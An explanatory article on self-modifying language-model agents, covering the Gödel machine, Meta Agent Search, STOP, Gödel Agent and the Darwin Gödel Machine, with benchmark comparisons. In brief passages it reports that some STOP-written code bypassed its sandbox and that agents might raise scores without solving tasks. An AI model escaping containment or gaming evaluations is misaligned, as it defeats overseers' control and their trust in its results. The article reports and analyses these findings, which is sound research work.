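# Archives of self-modifying AI agents: Meta Agent Search, Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine

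## What do these systems change about themselves, and where did the idea come from?

A self-modifying AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that edits its own source code to get better at some task. Gödel Agent (2024) rewrites its code while that code is running. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) builds up a collection of programming agents, each an edited copy of an earlier one. Meta Agent Search (2024) is related, but its main agent designs other agents and never changes itself. Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine are named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worth making.

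The edits can be quite ordinary. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from a single agent with two tools, a Bash shell for running commands and a file editor. The editor's `edit` command replaced the entire content of a file with text the agent supplied. To change one line of a thousand-line file, the agent had to write out all thousand lines again, and it could introduce a bug by miscopying any of the others. An agent later in the same run replaced `edit` with `str_replace`, which swaps one piece of text for another. If the old text does not occur in the file, or occurs more than once, the command changes nothing and returns an error, which prevents an ambiguous edit from changing the wrong part of the file. The agent also wrote tests for the new command, including one that checks that trying to replace a line that appears three times leaves the file unchanged.

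### Model and scaffold

The agent changed only its scaffold, the code around the language model, with its prompts, tools, memory and order of steps. (Some researchers call this a "harness".) Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the change, kept the same weights, which are the numbers set by training. A large pretrained model like this is called a foundation model, and it is "frozen" when nobody updates its weights during the experiment. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which can act through tools over several steps and use the result of one step to choose the next.

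*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the whole field by this division, into methods that update the model's weights and methods that update the scaffold. Updating the scaffold is typically faster and easier to undo. For now, these systems change only their own Python files. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts and produce a new model, but they left this for later because of the computing power required and the added complexity.

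That folder can make a large difference to performance. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a set of software repair tasks with an early scaffold built on document retrieval, and 28.3% with a scaffold named CodeR. These are the worst and best results on a public leaderboard, so the gap overstates what a typical edit could achieve, but it still suggests a lot of room for improvement through editing.

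A meta agent is an agent whose task is to write or modify agents. In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent is separate from the agents it designs. A self-referential system can read and change its own code, including the code that makes the changes, so the meta agent and the agent it modifies are the same program. In the example above, the agent with the old `edit` command is the parent and the agent with `str_replace` is the child. The parent's editor could already display a chosen range of lines, a feature added one generation earlier. A chain of such modifications is called a lineage. The archive stores the agents produced so far, with their scores, and the system draws new parents from it.

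### Two benchmarks

The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores come from two sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports, or "issues", from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. In one, a user of SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, because the code referred to a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives the report and the project's code, and must edit the files to fix the problem. It never sees the tests, and the task counts as solved only if all of them pass. Some tests fail on the original code and check that the problem is fixed; here, `kernS` has to return the expression 2x/(x−1). Others already passed before the edit and check that the repair hasn't broken something else.

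"Verified" refers to a screening in which 93 software developers examined 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three developers reviewing each task. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit, in which engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, a sixth of the benchmark. Every frontier model in the study could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks, and OpenAI has stopped reporting the score.

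Memorised fixes bias a comparison between parent and child agents less than one between rival models, because parent and child run on the same frozen model and share whatever it memorised. They could still affect the result, since a new scaffold might score higher just by being better at drawing those fixes out.

The other benchmark, Polyglot, comes from the developer of the coding agent Aider. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, it contains 225 of the hardest exercises from Exercism, a programming education site, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. In one Rust exercise, the agent must write a program that answers arithmetic questions written in English. "What is 5 plus 13?" should give 18. The program must work from left to right, ignoring the usual order of operations, so "What is 3 plus 2 multiplied by 3?" should give 15 rather than 9. The agent completes the files it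 receives without renaming existing functions, and unit tests check its answers.

On Aider's public leaderboard, a model that fails a task is given the test errors and a second attempt, and the headline score counts both attempts. Zhang and colleagues allow one attempt and never show the agent the test results, so their percentages are stricter and not directly comparable with the leaderboard's. A Polyglot task mostly involves writing one file from scratch, while a SWE-bench repair may require changes to several files.

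### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The idea of a machine that improves itself is much older than language models. Ren and colleagues trace it through I. J. Good, who in 1966 described an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines but gave no algorithm for it, and through Schmidhuber's 1987 work on systems that generate and evaluate modified descendants of themselves. EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program from the early 1980s, could revise its own problem-solving rules, but it relied heavily on its user to judge the results and remove bad rules by hand. A machine working alone needs another way to decide which changes to keep, and Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposed the strictest one available, mathematical proof.

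The machine begins with two pieces of software. A problem solver deals with the outside world, and any ordinary learning algorithm will do for this. A proof searcher runs alongside it. Their common goal is a utility function, typically

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's complete internal state, including its program, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value. Utility is thus the expected total reward from now on. The calculation accounts for the resources used in computing, so time spent searching for proofs has to gain at least as much reward as it uses up.

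The program also contains axioms. They describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, whatever the designer knows about the environment, the utility function, and the program's own initial code. (The last item sounds circular but isn't, just as a program can print its own text.) From these axioms the searcher tries out small programs that construct proofs. Along with each proof goes a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber names *switchprog*. The search goes on until some proof arrives at a statement of this form, the "target theorem":

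u(run switchprog now) > u(leave the program as it is and keep searching)

Only then does the machine run *switchprog*. The rewrite may replace the problem solver, the axioms or the proof searcher. It may even replace the utility function, if the new one is provably better by the old one's standard. Because the machine can rewrite its own foundations, it is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

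Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that whenever the machine carries out a rewrite by this procedure, starting the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This rules out adopting the first provable improvement when waiting for a better one would be worth more. The theorem holds for any utility function that can be written down formally, provided the axioms are consistent. The proof is short because the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of everything the unchanged program might find later, including better rewrites. If waiting for one of those were worth more, the inequality would be false and the searcher could not have proved it. The same inequality covers later self-modifications, because their effects are part of the expected reward, so the machine doesn't need a second system to check the first.

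The guarantee of optimality holds only for the world the machine's axioms describe, and consistent axioms can still be wrong about the real one. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine must pass over good changes whose usefulness it can't prove. A real machine, with limited time and memory, must also pass over those whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber gives an example that should be easy to prove useful: a change that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. The proof only has to show that the time saved over the machine's lifetime outweighs the short time spent making the change. It doesn't have to calculate the exact utility of making the change or of continuing without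 it.

### From proof to test

The faster subroutine produces the same output as before, but a new search tool changes the text a language model reads, and so changes everything it writes afterward. To prove that the tool would increase expected reward, someone would have to describe future tasks formally, including the bugs people will report next year, and then derive from the model's weights how it will respond to the tool's output across all of them. Nobody knows how to do either, although uncertainty alone wouldn't rule out a proof, since Schmidhuber's axioms can include probabilities and the target theorem concerns expected reward.

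Zhang and colleagues say that, without restrictive assumptions, it is impossible in practice to prove that a change will benefit an agent. Their examples are search tools and test runners. Whether such a tool helps depends on the model's training and on the task, and a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Their claim is weaker than saying that logic forbids such proofs. Schmidhuber had considered the logical objection in the form of Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. He replied that the theorem concerns infinite domains, while a machine with a limited life encounters a limited number of events.

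The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore runs each modified agent on a benchmark and records the score. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, which predates the Gödel machine, also tested self-modifications. It measured reward over time and undid changes that had not made reward come faster, but he considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory. Testing gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof, which covers the rest of the machine's life, including later rewrites. A score covers only a sample of tasks, and because a language model's answers vary from run to run, a small gain may be luck. Testing also requires running unverified code, whereas the Gödel machine has its proof before the new code runs. Partly for this reason, Zhang and colleagues confine their agents to sandboxes, which are isolated environments with strict time limits.

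The score is also an indirect measure. Zhang and colleagues want agents that are good at modifying themselves, but they measure how well the agents solve other people's programming problems. Their key stated assumption is that a better coder should be a better self-modifier, because editing one's own code is a coding task. An agent may also find ways to raise the score without solving the problems. But testing lets a system accept any improvement that shows up in the results, including those that no one could ever prove.

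A test can compare only agents that exist, though, not rewrites that nobody has tried. If the system always continues from the highest scorer, it can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even when a much better one lies several changes away. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) attributes this to deception, in which the measure of progress steers the search away from the goal. In a maze, the way out may first lead away from the exit, so a search that rewards closeness to the exit ends in a dead end beside it. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments with maze navigation and two-legged walking, a search that rewarded only novelty clearly beat one that rewarded progress. The intermediate designs on the way to a better one are called stepping stones. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017) notes that they can be ineffective by the objective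 and still lead to promising solutions later. Stanley and Lehman's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* gives the example of the magnetron, a power tube for radar that became the basis of the microwave oven after an engineer noticed it had melted the chocolate in his pocket. Open-ended exploration is search that keeps many such starting points available and does not always continue from the best. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes an earlier algorithm, Go-Explore, that stores an archive of interestingly different stepping stones, returns to them, explores onward and stores what it finds. The Darwin Gödel Machine does much the same with agents, and keeps a low-scoring one in the archive as long as it can still edit code.

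## How does Meta Agent Search design new agents?

Meta Agent Search keeps an archive of agents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but a separate meta agent writes every new one. The method comes from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), which also proposed a research area of the same name (ADAS). In ADAS, a search algorithm looks for agents that do well on an evaluation function. It chooses which agents to try from a search space, the set of agents a method can express. The evaluation function usually measures accuracy but could measure cost, speed or safety.

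The definition also covers some older methods with narrower search spaces. PromptBreeder changes the wording of an agent's prompts but not the order of its steps. GPTSwarm treats an agent as a graph of model calls and learns how to connect them, but it doesn't change the agent's tools.

Hu and colleagues search over Python code instead. Python is Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation, so in theory the search space contains every possible agent. People can read code, which helps with debugging and safety checks, and a search can build on existing software such as the agent framework LangChain. Language models have also been trained on a lot of code, but not on a notation invented for drawing graphs of agents. However, the space also contains a great many bad agents, so a search of 25 or 30 attempts may miss the good ones.

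### The search loop

Hu and colleagues give the meta agent a framework of under 100 lines that handles model calls and formats prompts. The meta agent defines a new agent by writing a single function, `forward`, which takes a question and returns an answer. In one example, `forward` prompts the model for an answer, prompts it again to act as a critic of that answer, and sends the criticism back for another attempt. It stops after five rounds of revision, or earlier if the critic finds nothing wrong.

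That design, Self-Refine, is one of the known agents that seed the archive. Another is chain-of-thought, which has the model reason step by step before answering. Self-consistency does this several times and combines the answers, for example by majority vote. In a debate agent, several copies of the model argue in different roles. The search then repeats these steps:

1. The meta agent reads a description of the task and the entire archive, including scores. The prompt asks it to look for lessons and stepping stones there and to propose "interestingly new agents" that will score well. It replies with its reasoning, a name and the code.
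2. It reviews its own proposal twice. In the first review it compares the design with the archive, replaces it if it isn't novel enough, and looks for mistakes. In the second it checks the code against a list of common errors that the researchers compiled.
3. The system runs the new agent on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent sees the error message and attempts a repair, up to five times.
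4. The agent enters the archive with its score, and the next iteration starts.

The meta agent receives all the earlier designs together, so there is no step that selects a parent. The meta agent can borrow from several designs, which Hu and colleagues compare to crossover in evolution.

### The ARC experiment

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a collection of puzzles about coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In the sample puzzle that the meta agent reads, a vertical line divides each grid, and the rule is to fold the right half onto the left.

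Hu and colleagues used puzzles from the easy public set with grids no larger than five by five, 20 for validation and 60 for testing. Each agent attempted every puzzle five times. In each attempt it wrote a program for the rule, and it could test the program on the example pairs. GPT-4 was the meta agent for 25 iterations, and the agents it designed used the cheaper GPT-3.5. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these scores and the other 2024 scores below don't indicate what agents can do now.

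The best agent designed by Meta Agent Search solved 13.7% of the test puzzles (about eight of 60), compared with 8.0% (about five) for self-consistency, the best hand-designed agent.

Hu and colleagues traced the best agent's ideas back through the run. In iteration 3, the meta agent wrote an agent that generates several answers, refines them and combines the best, and later designs tended to keep this outline. Feedback from diverse sources appeared in iteration 5, expert reviewers for qualities such as efficiency and simplicity in iteration 11, and simulated human feedback in iteration 12. None of these ideas produced a high score at first, but the best agent uses them all. It writes five programs and keeps those that solve at least one example pair. One model call generates human-like feedback on each program, and three more generate expert feedback on efficiency, readability and simplicity.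 After three rounds of revision, the agent ranks the programs by how many example pairs they solve and bases its answer on the top three.

This agent's code casts some doubt on how much the feedback helps. Before passing the comments on for revision, it splits them into separate words and removes duplicates with a Python `set`, which does not preserve order. The model that revises the program therefore receives unordered words instead of sentences. The agent's score may come mainly from writing many programs and checking them against the examples. A run without the feedback would have settled this, but Hu and colleagues do not report one.

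### Gains on other benchmarks

Hu and colleagues also ran separate 30-iteration searches on four question-answering benchmarks, with the same two models. DROP tests reading comprehension, and its F1 score gives partial credit for partly correct answers. MGSM contains school mathematics problems in several languages, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. OPRO, the prompt optimizer in the table, changes only an agent's prompts.

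| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt optimizer | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM (%) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU (%) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA (%) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

Agents found by Meta Agent Search beat hand-designed agents by 13.6 points on DROP (reading) and 14.4 on MGSM (mathematics), but by under 4 on MMLU and GPQA. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for many MMLU and GPQA questions, which no scaffold can supply. In mathematics and reading, it mostly had the knowledge it needed, and a better scaffold could catch its mistakes.

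Some of each gain may be luck. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) write that they confirmed with Hu and colleagues that every design was run on the test questions and the highest score was reported. As a rough estimate, if 25 designs were equally good, the highest of their 25 noisy scores would typically be about two standard errors above the true value. On ARC, where the standard error is about 2 points, luck could therefore account for about 4 points of the 5.7-point lead, though the hand-designed figure is itself the best of five, which offsets part of this. The same reasoning gives between 3 and 4 points on MGSM, MMLU and GPQA, and less than 1 on DROP. Most of the gain on DROP and MGSM remains after subtracting these amounts, while the gains on MMLU and GPQA are about what luck alone could produce.

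*Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026), which adapted the search to agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, gives an example of the effect. On one task, the selected agent scored 0.360 during the search but averaged only 0.337 when the researchers ran it again.

This problem affects tests on other benchmarks less, since a lucky score in mathematics doesn't carry over to reading. Hu and colleagues tested the top three MGSM agents on other benchmarks without further search. The best of them beat the best hand-designed agent by 25.9 points on GSM8K and 13.2 on GSM-Hard, two other sets of mathematics problems, and by 6.1 on DROP. The lead was about a point on MMLU, and all three scored slightly below the best hand-designed agent on GPQA.

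The ARC agents also worked with other models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the top three solved 48.3% of the puzzles, compared with 39.3% for Self-Refine, but the agent that had been best with GPT-3.5 solved only 38.7%. The change of model mattered more than the design. Plain chain-of-thought rose from 6.0% with GPT-3.5 to 25.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Does showing the whole archive help?

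If the meta agent learns from earlier designs, hiding them should make its new ones worse. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested this in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, with GPT-4o as the designer, GPT-3.5 inside the agents and 30 iterations. In one version the meta agent saw the whole archive, as in Meta Agent Search. In another it saw only the seven seed agents, so it couldn't see what it had already tried. In a third it saw the seven highest-scoring agents so far. They chose each final agent by its score on training questions and tested it on separate ones, so that a lucky test score couldn't affect the choice. They averaged the results over three runs.

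| Benchmark | Best seed agent | Whole archive shown | Only seeds shown | Best seven shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM (%) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (%) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA (%) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The search still beat the seed agents on average, but showing the whole archive did worse than showing none of the new designs. Most of that difference comes from MGSM, and the gap is under two points on the other three benchmarks. Hu and colleagues had seen something similar on MGSM, where starting with an empty archive raised the score from 53.4% to 67.5%. They suggested that the meta agent explored more widely without examples to follow. El and colleagues conclude that showing the best seven improves performance. It did clearly better than showing the whole archive, but on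 the test questions it did no better on average than showing only the seeds.

*When Context Hurts* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In software design tasks, earlier material anchored agents that would otherwise have explored freely, narrowing their choice of designs. But this doesn't fit all of El and colleagues' results. The agents written with the whole archive in view differed the most in which training questions they solved, and they were also the most expensive to run. Perhaps instructing the meta agent to produce something new pushes it toward odd and elaborate designs as the list of existing ones grows, though nobody has tested this.

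El and colleagues didn't test ARC, so their results don't directly contradict the history of the best ARC agent. But that history shows only that later designs resembled earlier ones. A meta agent without access to the earlier designs might have produced the same combination, because expert roles and rounds of feedback were already common in the literature it was trained on.

Later work suggests that the trouble lies in what the designer can see of the record. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, used the coding agent Claude Code as the designer and stored every earlier scaffold in a folder, with its score and a full log of its run. The designer searched the folder with ordinary command-line tools and chose what to read. On a text classification task, the median scaffold it wrote scored 50.0%. When it could see the code and scores but not the logs, the median fell to 34.6%,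 and adding written summaries raised it only to 34.9%. Attempts that didn't build on one another had a median of 34.0%. Code and scores alone therefore helped very little here, much as El and colleagues had found, while the logs made a large difference. Meta Agent Search shows the designer only the code and scores, and Hu and colleagues had named reading the logs as a promising next step.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of fitting a long history into a limited prompt. Its agents improved machine-learning programs and graphics-processor code, not other agents, over 50 or 100 attempts. The best method kept a short digest of every past attempt and let the agent reopen any of them in full. In all six combinations of model and benchmark, this method beat dropping the oldest attempts, by 8.6% on average. A single running summary gained only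 0.3%.

### Variety and cost

Meta Agent Search produces many agents, so it could in principle send each question to the agent most likely to solve it. This would help only if the agents were good at different things, but El and colleagues found that they mostly succeeded on the same questions, especially when the meta agent saw the best seven. Even so, when the meta agent saw only the seeds, the 90 agents from three runs together solved about 95% of the training questions. On MMLU and GPQA this is weak evidence of varied abilities, because the questions are multiple-choice and 90 agents could together answer nearly all of them by guessing. Guessing is much harder on MGSM, where the agents also solved 95% together, while the best agent in each run averaged 56%. Choosing between agents well might therefore improve results, but the search doesn't provide a way to do it.

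One run of search and evaluation cost Hu and colleagues about $500 on ARC and $300 on each of the other benchmarks. El and colleagues asked how many questions a designed agent must answer before this pays off. Suppose the search costs C, and the new agent costs c per question and answers a fraction a correctly. The seed agent costs c′ and answers a fraction a′ correctly. The two have the same cost per correct answer after n questions, where

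n = C / (a·c′/a′ − c)

If the denominator is zero or negative, the search never pays for itself. An agent that is right 10% more often must therefore cost less than 10% more per question, and the designed agents usually cost much more. El and colleagues found a break-even point only on DROP and MMLU, at around 15,000 questions, and only when the meta agent was given just the seeds. When it was given the whole archive, the search never recovered its cost on any of the four benchmarks. This calculation values every correct answer equally. Someone who needs high accuracy and can't discard wrong answers might still find the extra cost worthwhile.

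### Comparisons with other methods

*AFlow* (2024) criticized the search itself as inefficient because it adds designs one after another in a line. It instead used a tree search that can return to promising earlier designs, and supplied ready-made components for steps such as voting and revision. Later comparisons mostly favour AFlow. In *FlowMAS* (2026), it leads Meta Agent Search by 6 to 8 points on average with each of three models. In *HierFlow* (2026), it leads by 7 points, and Meta Agent Search also scores slightly below the hand-designed Self-Refine, 69.7 to 71.1. In *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), however, Meta Agent Search leads AFlow by 1.7 points and is only 0.8 behind the paper's own simpler method, which combines fixed components by rule. The paper also found that 23% of the designs Meta Agent Search generated were invalid. All four papers proposed their own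 methods, so there was little incentive to tune Meta Agent Search carefully.

Jwalapuram and colleagues compared six automatic design methods with self-consistency, which took a majority vote over five samples. With GPT-5 on GPQA, Meta Agent Search scored 85.2% at a total cost of $832, while self-consistency scored 87.4% at a cost of $46. On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching through documents, Meta Agent Search scored 67.6% and self-consistency 83.9%. Meta Agent Search did slightly better in a few cases, such as a set of very hard mathematics problems with GPT-5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Meta Agent Search, because the researchers cut the search to as few as five iterations on the most expensive tasks and reported the best of several measurements for self-consistency. On GPQA, where they inspected the search closely, validation scores often peaked early and then fell. The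 features that helped most were forms of self-consistency, which was in the archive from the start.

Automatic design has done better in some other studies. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that designs from AFlow and a similar method clearly beat hand-made ones, and that a single agent could carry out the same steps in one conversation for less money. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, Lee and colleagues' system produced a scaffold that solved 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the strong hand-built scaffold it started from. However, the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the test questions hidden and gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to build an agent for each of five domains. The coding agents, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, rarely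 matched the human-designed baselines, and their results varied widely between runs, so using a stronger designer had not solved the problem by mid-2026.

### A designer that stays the same

The archive grows during a run of Meta Agent Search, but the meta agent doesn't change. In every iteration, the same model follows the same instructions, reviews its draft twice and gets five attempts at a repair. What it reads from the archive mattered a great deal on MGSM. The search could not reveal this, so El and colleagues had to rewrite the loop by hand to find out. The designer in Meta-Harness can choose what to read, but its instructions and tools also stay fixed.

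Meta Agent Search is therefore not self-referential. Hu and colleagues acknowledged this limit and proposed "higher-order ADAS" as future work, in which a search would also redesign the meta agent. This is possible in principle because the meta agent is itself an agent defined in code. Zhang and colleagues later used a fixed designer as a baseline for the Darwin Gödel Machine, to test whether letting the designer change makes a difference.

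## How can an agent rewrite the code that is running it?

A program that improves other programs can also work on its own code. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, a year before Meta Agent Search appeared.

### STOP

STOP begins with a short program called the seed improver. The improver receives some code, a function that scores such code, and access to a language model. It asks the model for several better versions, scores them and returns the best. STOP then runs the improver on itself:

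I(t) = I(t−1)( û, I(t−1), L )

I(t) is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is the "meta-utility", the function that scores improvers. This function runs an improver on a set of ordinary tasks and averages the scores of the resulting solutions. The old improver appears twice on the right-hand side, first as the program that runs and then as the text it rewrites.

The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits, labeled by whether an unknown subset of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the solution must predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, average accuracy over five runs rose as the improver rewrote itself, but with GPT-3.5 it fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. Some of its improvers replaced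 random strings in the code they were given, which did little damage to a short solution but more to the improver's longer code.

GPT-4 wrote improvers that used well-known search methods, such as keeping the best few candidates and developing each of them further. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and applied it unchanged to five new tasks. It beat the seed improver on all five. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. The model never saw the parity puzzle while it was rewriting the improver, so it had little chance to write tricks that work only on that puzzle.

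In a small fraction of attempts, the code that the models wrote bypassed the sandbox that was supposed to contain it.

Zelikman and colleagues do not regard STOP as full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same. They also point out that an improver can get better at ordinary tasks without getting better at improving itself. STOP's improvers also cannot change the fixed loop that calls them one after another, each finishing before its replacement starts.

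### An update rule that rewrites itself

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, opened that loop to editing as well. They describe earlier systems, including Meta Agent Search, with a fixed update rule:

π(t+1) = I( π(t), r(t) ), where r(t) = U( E, π(t) )

The policy π is the code that solves the task, for example a function that sends a mathematics problem to a language model and returns the answer. E is the environment, here a set of problems with known answers. The utility function U runs the policy in that environment and gives it a score, r. The improving procedure I takes the current policy and its score and returns the next policy. The index t counts the updates, and the improving procedure has no t because it never changes.

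Gödel Agent uses this rule instead:

π(t+1), I(t+1) = I(t)( π(t), I(t), r(t), g )

The improving procedure now has a subscript t too, because it takes its own code as an input and returns a new version of itself along with the new policy. The other new symbol, g, is a goal written in ordinary language, such as solving the problems as accurately as possible.

Another way to improve I would be to build a second designer above it, but that designer would be fixed, and improving it would require a third. Yin and colleagues give this endless hierarchy as their reason for letting I modify itself, and *Hyperagents* (2026) later makes the same argument. Even in Gödel Agent's rule, though, U has no subscript t because it doesn't change over time. The agent may change how it looks for improvements, but the score used to judge them comes from outside.

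Gödel Agent can change its method of searching, which Meta Agent Search cannot do. Yin and colleagues write that self-reference lets the agent search the whole space of possible designs, and the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) repeats this, but the search space of Meta Agent Search already contained every possible policy.

### How the program changes while it runs

The improving procedure starts with four actions:

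- **Inspect itself.** The agent reads its current code, including the improving procedure, from the memory of the running program.
- **Interact.** It runs the current policy on validation problems and receives the score and other feedback.
- **Update itself.** It replaces part of the policy or of the improving procedure with code that the language model has just written.
- **Continue improving.** It calls the main function again to begin another round.

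The main function gives the language model the agent's code, the latest score and the goal. The model replies with a list of actions, and a second function carries them out in order. If one of the actions is "continue improving", the main function calls itself, and the model writes a new list using what it has learned so far.

The updates use monkey patching, which replaces code in a program while it runs. In Python, a function's name is a label attached to a piece of code in memory. An assignment such as `agent_module.solver = new_solver` moves the label to new code, so the next call to `solver` runs the new version without a restart.

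The agent can replace its main function in the same way. A call already in progress runs the old code to its end, so if the main function were one long loop, patching it would not affect the loop in progress. Because the main function instead calls itself for each round, Python looks up its name again each time and finds the new version. The agent can therefore change how it will plan the next round during the current one.

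Unlike Schmidhuber's machine, the agent doesn't have to show that an edit is useful before making it. It doesn't have to test the edit afterward either. Testing is one of the actions the model can choose, and the prompt only recommends it.

Yin and colleagues gave Gödel Agent tools for reasoning before acting, handling errors, running code and calling language models, although they present it as free of human-designed routines. The prompt also lists techniques for it to explore, including debate between models, "step-back abstraction" (starting from general principles) and assigning roles. All three are among the hand-designed agents that Gödel Agent was meant to outperform.

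### Results against Meta Agent Search

Yin and colleagues used the same four question-answering benchmarks as Hu and colleagues. They ran six independent self-improvement cycles per benchmark, each with at most 30 iterations. GPT-4o made the edits, and the policy began as plain chain-of-thought. In the constrained version, the policy had to use GPT-3.5 and had no internet access. The unrestricted version had neither limit. The results date from 2024, and the models are now well out of date.

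| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent, constrained | Gödel Agent, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| MGSM (%) | 28.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 | 90.6 |
| MMLU (%) | 65.4 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 87.9 |
| GPQA (%) | 29.2 | 34.6 | 34.9 | 55.7 |

The constrained version is the fair comparison with Meta Agent Search. Its lead is tiny on GPQA and small on DROP and MMLU. On MGSM, the mathematics benchmark, it leads by 10.8 points, far more than the margin of error of about 3.5 points on each score. That margin accounts for the choice of test questions but not for variation between runs.

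Gödel Agent's lead on MGSM also depends on which Meta Agent Search result one uses. Yin and colleagues took the 53.4% from Hu and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning the search. That paper also reported 67.5% for a search that started with an empty archive, which is higher than Gödel Agent's 64.2%. A full run of 30 iterations cost about $15 for Gödel Agent, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. Yin and colleagues attribute the lower cost to the feedback, which lets the agent change direction during a run and so converge faster.

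The winning policies are simpler than the method that produced them. The best one for MGSM prompts GPT-3.5 for five step-by-step answers, with instructions to check each step and give a whole number, and returns the most common answer. This is self-consistency with a few extra instructions. Yet in Hu and colleagues' experiments, self-consistency scored only 28.2% on MGSM with GPT-3.5. The wording of the prompt, the format of the reply or how the program reads it may explain much of the difference. The best GPQA policy also votes over five answers, but it sets the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The five answers will then be almost identical, so the vote can't add much.

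A fixed designer could have written either policy. Testing whether self-reference helped would require a version of Gödel Agent that can edit the policy but not the improving procedure, and Yin and colleagues report no such run. They did compare the agent with 30 independent samples that used the starting prompt. The samples stayed around 30% on MGSM while Gödel Agent's score climbed. This shows that the edits beat repeated sampling, but a fixed designer would also make edits.

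### Crashes and wrong turns

Yin and colleagues also ran 100 trials on MGSM to see how often the process went wrong. Performance dropped temporarily in 92% of them, and in 14% the final policy was worse than the one the agent started with. Another 4% ended unexpectedly, usually because the agent had broken the procedure it used to improve itself.

The code from one MGSM run includes an example of a bad rewrite. The sixth version of the policy no longer used a language model. It searched the problem for English words, even though MGSM covers several languages. It added up all the numbers if it found "sum" or "total", and answered 0 if it recognized nothing. By the fourteenth version, the policy was calling GPT-3.5 again, with instructions to check the arithmetic. The twentieth contained a meaningless comment about building a "rabbit-proof syntax tactline".

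Gödel Agent's algorithm has no step that keeps improvements and rolls back regressions, although Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) write on the project page for the published version that the agent does this. The prompt tells the model to restore the original state if a bug persists. The agent often recovers, but not reliably, and 14% of trials finished below their starting point.

Two tools that the researchers supplied greatly improved Gödel Agent's score on MGSM. The score fell from 64.2% to 50.8% without the option to reason before acting, and to 49.4% without error handling. Error handling catches a failed operation, stops the current list of actions and passes the error message to the next round. Both reduced scores are below Meta Agent Search's 53.4%, so Gödel Agent's advantage depended on parts that people had designed.

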